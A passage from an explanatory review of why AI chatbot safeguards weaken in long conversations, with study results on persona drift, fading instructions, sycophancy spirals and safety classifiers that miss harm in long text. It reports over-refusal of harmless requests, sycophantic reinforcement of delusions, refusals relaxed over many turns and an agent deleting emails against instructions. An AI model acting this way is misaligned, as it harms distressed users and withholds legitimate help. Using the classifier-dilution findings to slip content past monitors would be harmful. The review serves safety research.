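The prompts demanded a harmful persona from the start, so this did not test long conversations. The only evidence on capping in longer conversations comes from the case studies, which the researchers replayed with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen still comforted the isolated user but gently suggested contact with other people. A real user might have reacted differently to the better replies, either positively or by pushing back.

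A fixed floor also works only if the axis means the same thing late in a conversation as it did at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that some directions inside a model change meaning. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a direction that separated true answers from false ones. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, its activations for false answers on that subject lay on the "true" side.

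The model's replies also became less accurate, falling from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The researchers also found that pushing activations along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They didn't test the Assistant Axis, but capping might have the same problem.

The changes that Lampinen and colleagues saw depended more on the role the model was playing than on how much text was in its context. When they replayed an argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. A science fiction story about a conscious chatbot had much less effect. The changes were larger in the 27B model than in the 12B, and small in the 4B, so a bigger model isn't necessarily more stable.

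### Changing a model's stated opinions

A model's opinions can also change while its persona stays the same. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, had them discuss or read something, and then asked the same questions again.

In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma, or of whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion test, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position. In other tests, the models either read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a political topic themselves, then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control.

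| Answers that changed | After debate | After persuasion with facts | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

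A changed answer can be safer than the original. The researchers chose risky requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. Some of GPT-5's changes were probably towards caution, because Claude Sonnet 4 often refused and tended to persuade its partner that the request was harmful.

Geng and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by varying the persuasion from 2 to 10 rounds. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated answers early, and further rounds had little effect on those answers. But their actions, such as which software tool they chose for a task, kept changing with more rounds. A short test of a model's stated answers could therefore miss later changes in its actions. Each extra round also added an argument, so the number of arguments may have mattered more than the number of rounds.

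Reading gives a somewhat cleaner test, since nobody is arguing with the model. The researchers compared the effects of reading 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. The models' answers generally changed more as they read more of two conservative books, while with two progressive books, any change usually came early. The models' first answers had leaned progressive, which left more room for the conservative books to change them.

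Blacking out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question didn't consistently reduce the effect. The text's general slant seems to have mattered more than particular arguments, and a longer text with the same slant exposes the model to more of it.

### Longer conversations and newer models

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 turns and found drift in the opposite direction. They assigned each model a fictional character in the system prompt, such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, and asked it the same test questions at ten points in the conversation. Over time, the models kept to their characters less and behaved more like their default assistants.

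They also refused harmful requests more often. At the start, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 turns it refused. The characters faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they chatted about the characters' lives. A long conversation can therefore move a model toward its assistant character as well as away from it, depending partly on where the model starts and what the user talks about.

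The same kind of fading may affect the simulated users in many of these experiments. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that when a model played a user in conversations of 20–40 messages, its activations became less typical of a user as the conversation went on. The later turns of simulated conversations may therefore be less realistic than the early ones, which is a particular problem for research on long chats.

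Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, instead used real sessions of people working with AI coding agents. The session they studied most closely had 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps by the agent. At 12 points, they copied the conversation, asked an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it fitted the usual assistant style. An answer like "I don't have preferences" scored high, and a plain "Python" scored low.

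The researchers then asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, a comparison most other studies of drift lack. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler, so length alone can't explain the difference.

The drift also didn't build up. Across 57 sessions, it was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. In the main test, the models saw only about 30,000 characters of the session at each point, which could have hidden a build-up, but the pattern was the same when they saw the full text. Shuffled passages and unrelated real sessions had a similar effect, so no particular series of events caused the change.

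This may not contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding kept models near the assistant end. They measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model's preferences. A model could handle the code like an ordinary assistant and still answer a personal question less guardedly than it would in a new chat.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the larger set of sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but the five judges the researchers compared disagreed about whether there was any drop. Naming a favourite programming language is also harmless, so these results are weak evidence about safety in a crisis. There is reason for caution about fixes like capping, because when the researchers pushed a model's activations along one axis, its answers didn't return to the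 usual style.

Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between them.

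## What else weakens safeguards over a long conversation?

Researchers have proposed at least six causes besides persona drift, which can't explain every failure in a long conversation. Several may contribute to failures in the same chat. Some affect the model's replies, while others affect the user, the stored text or the classifiers around the model.

### Fading instructions

To write each word, a language model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so the average weight per token falls as the conversation grows. If all tokens in Dana's chat got equal weight, the company's instructions would receive 91% of the attention after turn 1 and 5% after turn 200.

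Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether models follow their instructions less as a conversation goes on. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they swapped the incoming message for a test question, and a short program scored whether the answer still obeyed the prompt. In 200 conversations using the open-weight model LLaMA2-chat-70B, the chatbot gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other copy's.

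The researchers also measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If the model had weighted all tokens equally, that share would have declined smoothly with every new token, so dilution alone doesn't explain the pattern. As the researchers point out, this result shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. When they artificially increased attention to the prompt, the larger model followed it better, which is stronger evidence of a causal link. However, the larger model's score on a general knowledge test fell.

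Later work also suggests that instructions lose influence as a conversation continues. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study by Robinette and colleagues in which several kinds of model followed instructions less as conversations grew longer. Dongre and colleagues found that reminders of the task narrowed the gap they measured, which is consistent with this explanation.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, looked for the fading inside the model. He or she took two prompts that differed, sometimes by a single word, put the same human-written text after each, and compared the activations. Any remaining difference had to come from the prompt. It shrank roughly according to this formula:

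difference ∝ t^(−α)

Here t is the number of tokens since the prompt, and α was about 0.55–0.7 in most layers of the trained models. If α is 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens is a quarter of the difference after 100. Increasing attention to the prompt to cancel the dilution stopped the decay, at least in a model early in its training, but in multi-turn conversations an increase produced only a trend towards better instruction following. The models were small, and the texts ran to only about 2,000 tokens.

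There is therefore fairly good evidence that instructions fade, but weaker evidence that this makes chatbots unsafe. *DelusionEval* tested GPT-5.4 without a product's system prompt, and the model still discouraged self-harm less often after a longer history, so fading company instructions can't have caused that. Fading can also make a model safer, as it did in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' test when models stopped playing fictional characters. Rules are most likely to fade when a company puts them in the system prompt without also training the model to follow them.

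### Imitation of earlier replies

A model reads its own earlier replies, so complying once can make it more likely to comply again. In Dana's conversation, the chatbot discussed doses in general terms at turn 90, which makes a specific number of pills at turn 160 look like the next step in a discussion it has already accepted. Attackers exploit this by filling long prompts with examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests.

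The best-known evidence concerns ordinary mistakes rather than safety. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The user mentions only in the last message that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before then would say three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of 12.

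Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model got it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message brought performance back to about 95% of the original level, so rewording the instruction wasn't the cause. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied too heavily on their wrong answers.

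The drop appeared even in conversations of two turns. Most of it came from inconsistency. The models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. That could also explain why models guess early, but not why a model would stick to a guess after the user has supplied the missing fact.

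In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran conversations in which the model received an instruction in pieces. They kept the user messages the same but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" to isolate the effect of those replies. Average performance rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the instruction in pieces had lowered the scores of the five models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, by 0.14–0.22, so replacing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

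In a smaller set of conversations, the researchers repeated the word "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The improvement was almost identical (0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version), so the content of the replies mattered, not their length. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong result, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Replacing earlier replies can remove mistakes, but it can also remove work that the model still needs.

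Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found similar problems in real chat logs. One user asked for code to analyse data with one method, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its old code, which caused a bug. The researchers call this "context pollution". When they removed the old reply, the new code worked.

None of these experiments tested refusals or replies to people in distress. The closest safety evidence comes from Aquilina and colleagues, who found that models intervened less after accepting a run of delusional premises, but that was a correlation. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became safer after reading 116 turns of another model's bad replies. Imitation is therefore probably a real tendency that some newer models can overcome.

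### Training on short exchanges

A model may behave well in situations like those in its training but less predictably in others. If a developer mostly rewards safe answers to single messages, the model gets little training in refusing harmful requests on turn 150 of a friendly conversation.

Li and colleagues (2024) thought the fundamental cause of the drift they measured was that models are trained on text or single exchanges but used in open-ended conversations. They didn't test this idea by training a model differently.

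There is better evidence that tests have been too short. Laban and Hayashi write that researchers have mostly tested models by giving them complete instructions in a single message, and that even multi-turn tests often consist of separate small tasks. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that existing collections of role-playing dialogues averaged only about five to ten turns. In February 2026, OpenAI was still describing its simulations of long mental health conversations as new.

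It is harder to establish how much safety training used single messages. Developers tend to train for what they measure, so testing on short conversations makes it more likely that they also trained on short ones, but doesn't prove it.

*DIAL* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It describes a method for making a model keep to a requested theme or style, and scores how well the model does so over ten turns. In a second version, the researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests and changed nothing else. That version scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation, while the original had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. Longer training examples reduced the drift in this case. It is unclear whether they would do the same for replies about suicide, because keeping to a theme is a much simpler task than judging what a distressed person needs.

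### Sycophancy and a user who changes too

A long conversation can become more harmful even if the chatbot behaves the same way throughout, because the user changes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen, in which the user is perfectly logical but assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

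Suppose Dana wonders whether her former partner is reading her messages. He isn't, but she starts out thinking there's a 50% chance that he is. At each turn she says either that he is or that he isn't, with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the view Dana has just voiced.

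Evidence for her suspicion is 1.5 times as likely if he is spying on her as if he isn't (60% ÷ 40%). Each reply that supports the suspicion therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5.

| Supporting replies minus opposing ones | Odds that he is spying | Dana's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
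| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

At 77% confidence, Dana voices her suspicion in about three turns out of four. A sycophantic chatbot then confirms it, which makes her more likely to voice it next time. If she happens to lean the other way early on, the same feedback can make her certain of the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 turns at each level of sycophancy. They counted a conversation as catastrophic if the user ever became at least 99% sure of a false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, the rate was clearly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

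The researchers also tested a chatbot that could choose which facts to mention but could not state false ones, and a user who knew that chatbots might flatter her. Both changes reduced the risk without removing it. The informed user was safer with a chatbot that flattered her nearly all the time than with one that flattered her less often, because constant flattery was easier to notice.

In these simulations, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy is the same at turn 100 as at turn 1, yet the user may be in far more danger by then. The constant rate is consistent with *DelusionEval*, in which GPT-5.4 flattered users about as much after a short history as after a long one. A company could therefore measure a steady rate of flattery and still have a product that does more harm in longer chats.

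The simulations show that such a spiral is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens to real people. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and treats every reply as fresh evidence, whereas Dana could ask a friend or have her phone checked. But a real user may be less logical than the simulated one, or may start out more than half convinced.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for mutual influence between users and chatbots in real conversations. They used 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, drawn from the same donated logs that Moore and colleagues had studied. A model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

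The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, an effect that fades over time. They estimated four kinds of influence separately. The half-life in the table is the number of turns after which a message's influence has halved.

| Influence | Half-life in turns | Typical effect on the odds of a delusional message | Share of messages with odds at least 7.4 times higher |
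|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times | 3.2% |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 times | 0.8% |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 times | 2.8% |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 3.0 times | 25.8% |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but more than three quarters of that effect disappeared within one turn. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies lasted much longer. It often produced new delusional replies before the effect of earlier ones had faded, so the effects added up. The statistical model fit the logs much worse when the chatbot's influence on the user was left out, which suggests that chatbots do more than echo what users already believe.

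These results support both mutual reinforcement and the imitation of earlier replies, but they don't prove that either causes delusions. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject will naturally contain many delusional messages in a row. For each message, the labelling model's input included the three messages before it, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike. Mehta and colleagues say that a proper experiment would be unethical because it would mean trying to provoke delusions in people.

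In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups of users. They based the first on Reddit users who often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and the second on people who wrote about subjects such as cooking and physics. Over 34 turns with GPT-5 and two small open-weight models, the first group's language became steadily more delusional, while the second group's stayed level or became less so. The rise was much smaller when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user's language had become, so the chatbot's behaviour made a difference, at least in the simulation. But a language model played every user, and a model imitating a troubled person may escalate more readily than a real person would.

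### Warning signs that drop out of view

Suppose Dana mentions at turn 3 that she has been saving up her sleeping pills, and at turn 150 she asks how long the pills keep. The question is alarming if the earlier message is still in the chatbot's context, but it looks like an ordinary question about storage if the app has since dropped or summarised that message.

In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, summaries often dropped the user's instruction not to delete emails. Repeating the instruction straight after the summary cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100, so most of the failures depended on the missing instruction.

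In sessions where an agent used software tools, summaries of texts about 10,000 tokens long kept up to roughly 90% of the users' standing instructions, and the share fell as the texts grew towards 100,000 tokens. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved none of the instructions users gave at the start.

This is strong evidence about instructions, but nobody in these tests was in distress. A summary might be more likely to keep an explicit statement about suicide, which is striking, than a remark about saving pills, particularly if the rest of the conversation is about recipes or work. Even with the full conversation available, GPT-5.5 usually fell short of the support workers' standard in Peart and colleagues' test when the warning signs were scattered.

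Shortening the history can also help. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each of the model's old replies with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as those based on the full history, and sometimes better ones. They kept the user's messages in full, though, and that is where warning signs would appear. An app could reduce imitation by shortening the chatbot's old replies, but shortening the user's messages as well risks losing what Dana wrote at turn 3.

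### Classifiers that miss harm in long text

The last proposed cause is in the safety classifiers, which are separate from the chatbot. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested whether these classifiers still detect harmful content inside a long text. They placed harmful and harmless passages individually in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. The longest texts are about as long as 110 turns of Dana's conversation.

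They tested 15 classifiers, counting the strict and lenient settings of two separately. On average, the share of harmful texts that the classifiers detected fell by 50 percentage points from the shortest length to the longest. The classifiers differed widely, as four examples show.

| Harmful texts detected | About 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 16,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
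| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |

WildGuard's 0.1% is partly due to unreadable outputs, which the researchers scored as errors. At the longest length, about 40% of its outputs were unreadable, counting harmful and harmless texts together. A real product might block a message or let it through when the output is unreadable, depending on how the company set it up.

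To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Average detection fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. So about a third of the decline seems to come from length itself, and the rest from the harmful part making up a smaller share of the text.

Attention also appears to be involved. In six classifiers that the researchers examined more closely, attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the text grew. Hiding everything except that passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Showing the classifiers an equally short piece of random filler instead lowered detection to 24.0%, so shortening the text wasn't enough by itself.

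This cause has the clearest experimental support of the six, because the researchers kept the harmful content the same and changed what surrounded it. When they repeated the test with real chat logs as filler, the average detection rate of the same six classifiers fell from 68.7% to 27.3%. But these were open-source classifiers, and OpenAI's or Microsoft's systems may do better or worse.

How well a classifier works depends largely on how much of the conversation the app has it read. If it reads only Dana's latest message, the rest of the conversation can't dilute that message, but the question about how long pills keep will look harmless. If it reads the whole conversation, it will also read the remark from turn 3, but may give that remark too little weight.

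The results also matter for Salmani and Lewis's study, which used Llama Guard 4 to label the replies. If the classifier read the whole conversation each time, it probably missed more unsafe replies as the text grew, which would mean that safety declined more steeply than they reported. The same error could also explain part of the apparent improvement in the simulated user's messages. Neither problem arises if the classifier read each message on its own.

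### Which causes did Microsoft and OpenAI name?

Microsoft's first explanation was that Bing could lose track of which question it was answering. This is closest to the failures that Laban and Hayashi measured, in which models kept relying on early answers and made poor use of later information. The system prompt's weakening influence might also have contributed, but Microsoft's explanation was about confusion over the user's question, not about the system prompt.

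Microsoft's second explanation was that the model copied the user's tone. Mehta and colleagues found that the user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, so copying could explain a hostile reply to a hostile message. Bing's repeated declarations of love to Roose fit better with the chatbot imitating its own earlier replies, a cause that Microsoft's post didn't mention.

OpenAI's statement that parts of the safety training "may degrade" best fits the explanation that models are trained on short exchanges. But the statement mainly describes a result, which imitation of earlier replies could also produce. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had sometimes underrated how serious a message was. This resembles the failures in *LongGuard*, but OpenAI didn't link those errors to conversation length.

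## What remedies have been tried, and how well do they work?

Retraining the model has produced the best results so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both report large improvements on difficult test conversations, but some of those tests leave out much of what goes wrong in long chats. There is little or no published evidence for several other remedies, including break reminders.

### Caps and break reminders

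The most direct remedy is to keep conversations short, as Microsoft did with Bing's turn caps. A cap reduces the risk only if the chatbot is safer when it starts afresh, and it can harm someone in distress. If a user mentioned at turn 3 that she had been saving up her sleeping pills, a five-turn cap would cut her off two turns later, and the next chat might begin without a record of what she said.

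OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists "gentle reminders to take breaks" among the changes to ChatGPT. A reminder doesn't change the model's context, so if a user takes a break after 150 turns and returns to the same chat, the model still processes those 150 turns. The reminder can help only if the user does something else, such as going to bed, phoning a friend or starting a new chat.

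Taking a break could help in a spiral like the one Chandra and colleagues simulated, where the user heard only from the chatbot. But OpenAI gave no separate results for its break reminders, so it's unclear how many people take the breaks or whether they benefit.

### Retraining the model

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and trained the model with them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

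| Subject | Fewer bad replies in real use | Fewer bad replies according to clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. All three methods show an improvement, but for psychosis and emotional reliance, the automated tests show a larger one than the other two methods do.

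The design of those tests helps explain why. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), another model checks each reply for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, so a cold or useless reply could pass. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. This selection lowers the old model's score, so a new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would still appear to improve.

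OpenAI created a separate test for long conversations, using realistic scenarios that it expected to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". This was OpenAI's most direct response to the problem it admitted in August, but the figure is hard to interpret. If 95% is the share of conversations without a bad reply, it is a good result for hard cases. If it is the share of individual replies that were acceptable, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 92% chance of at least one failure, assuming replies are independent.

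The test also covered only conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so the model mainly had to keep refusing. A model could refuse every time and still tell Dana it loves her, or fail to ask about the pills she mentioned earlier.

OpenAI's clinical experts agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. A score of 95% therefore measures how well a model meets OpenAI's standard, which some clinicians would apply differently.

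Outside researchers still found problems after the update. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that chatbots' behaviour towards simulated users became more concerning as conversations went on. The behaviour worsened earliest and most sharply when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or have their experiences glorified. Conversations followed four typical patterns: almost no escalation, a gradual rise, a rise straight after the first turn, and a rise followed by recovery. An average over all conversations would hide the ones that recovered.

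Developers can also train models for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training to address this produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". OpenAI gives no figures, but the result fits the explanation that models behave less reliably in interactions longer than those they were trained on. *DIAL* reports a similar result from adding unrelated turns to training examples.

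Activation capping, which corrects a model's activations as the model generates text, is a possible alternative, but the only evidence for it from longer conversations comes from a few case studies.

### Moving the conversation to a safer model

OpenAI also began rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models, but it gave no separate results for this either. The new model has to continue a conversation that another model may already have handled badly, so replay tests are a good way to judge whether rerouting could work.

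Anthropic has published results from its replay tests on conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm. The table compares them with results from two easier kinds of test.

| Appropriate responses | One message with a clear risk | Simulated conversation | Real conversation begun by an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
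| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

Opus 4.1 was 1.4 percentage points behind Opus 4.5 on single messages, but 55 points behind when the models had to take over a real conversation. A company that tested only single messages would have had little reason to prefer the newer model for rerouted conversations. However, the tests differ in more than length. In the simulated conversations, for example, a model could also lose marks for refusing too much or pushing crisis resources too hard.

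Recovering from flattery proved much harder. In a similar test of conversations in which an older Claude model may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The models seem better at avoiding flattery from the start than at stopping it later. When they handled the whole conversation themselves, in simulations lasting dozens of exchanges, all three had sycophancy scores 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1's.

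Anthropic attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found this could feel excessive to users. It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5, which then corrected course less often.

Rerouting could make this problem worse, because the chatbot's tone may change mid-conversation. Suppose that at turn 150 Dana tells her devoted companion chatbot that she prefers it to real people. OpenAI gives an example of its retrained model replying to a similar remark. The reply begins warmly, then continues, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." That is a sensible answer on the first turn, but after months of affection Dana might feel rejected.

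She might then argue with the chatbot or, as Nicholls and colleagues warned, leave for a more agreeable one. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed more often when teenagers pushed back against a refusal, so a safer reply doesn't guarantee a safer conversation. Rerouting early would probably be less jarring than rerouting late.

### Strengthening the system prompt

A company can rewrite its system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows how much difference the prompt can make. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different outer safeguards. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, a second Claude model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation towards harm, and the conversation passes only if every reply is appropriate.

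| Child safety tests of Fable 5.1 | Without a system prompt | With the app's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single messages handled safely | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Conversations handled appropriately throughout | 84% | 100% |

The simulated user's gradual steering is a more likely cause of the gap between 99.90% and 84% than the larger number of replies. At a constant failure rate of 0.1% per reply, conversations would need about 174 replies for 16% of them to fail.

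With the system prompt, the model passed every conversation. This doesn't prove the prompt still works at turn 200, since other researchers have found that instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. Anthropic names long conversations as an area that needs more work. Its experts found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn". They did not find these problems throughout the tests, and the system prompt only partly corrected them.

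The prompt also makes the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Across all subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless single messages without the prompt and 0.34% with it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 0.59% to 1.54%. These rates are low, but a nurse asking about overdoses could occasionally get a refusal.

Progress between models is uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed this. The same month, it reported that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

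Scores from different months may not be comparable, because Anthropic changes its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 originally scored 82% in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. *Section 8*, an online summary of a later Anthropic system card, gives it 64% and Claude Mythos Preview 94%. By then the graders were also checking whether the model referred users to crisis services and was clear about its role as an AI, so Opus 4.6's score may have fallen without any change in the model.

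### Carrying warnings forward

A safer model can still miss danger if the message that reveals it is in another conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*). A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For now they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

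If Dana mentions in one chat that she has saved pills, then asks in another how long they keep, a note from the first chat would let ChatGPT connect the two. It could then ask how she is and decline to give details that might help her hurt herself.

OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a single conversation. In long single conversations, the rate of safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, across separate conversations and found gains of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

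OpenAI didn't give the rates before or after the change, and a relative gain says little without them:

| Safe replies before | Safe replies after a 50% gain | Unsafe replies before and after | Fall in unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 80% to 70% | 13% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% to 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% to 10% | 75% |

The update would have prevented most of the failures in the last row, but the model would still fail in seven out of ten cases in the first row.

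If OpenAI meant a relative gain of 50%, the earlier model failed in at least a third of these cases, because any success rate above two thirds would have risen past 100%. If it meant 50 percentage points, the earlier model failed in at least half.

That contrasts sharply with the "over 95%" that OpenAI had reported for long conversations seven months earlier. The two tests probably measured different skills. In the October test, the model had to keep refusing users who asked for self-harm instructions, while in the May test it had to notice that an earlier message changed the meaning of a later one. The second task seems to be much harder for models. Peart and colleagues' results with scattered warning signs also suggest this, though their test covered milder signs than OpenAI's and may not have included ChatGPT's safety summaries.

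The notes also carry risks because they can be inaccurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If Dana had asked about hoarded pills for a short story and the note left out the story, ChatGPT might treat her as suicidal the next time she mentioned her prescription, and she might not know why.

A safety summary that mentions suicidal thoughts is also among the most private things a company could store about someone. OpenAI says it keeps these summaries "only for a limited time", but doesn't say how long, or whether users can read and correct them. By comparison, it says it may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A similar stated limit for safety summaries would let users judge the risk. Without one, some people might avoid telling ChatGPT about a crisis, and it would have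 no summary of the crisis to use later.

In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how much users liked replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes rarely disrupt everyday conversations, but it doesn't show how people in distress feel when a note changes the reply.

### Watching the whole conversation

A company can also have separate software assess the conversation as a whole. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe a monitor for what they call Conversational Risk Accumulation, in which each message looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole becomes harmful. It tracks three signals:

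- **Drift:** how far the conversation has moved from the user's original aim.
- **Information:** how much the chatbot has revealed about particular people, organisations or places, with confidential details counting for more than public ones.
- **Compliance:** whether the chatbot's refusals have become rarer over the last few turns.

The simplest version scales each signal to between 0 and 1 and combines them:

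risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × information + 0.20 × compliance

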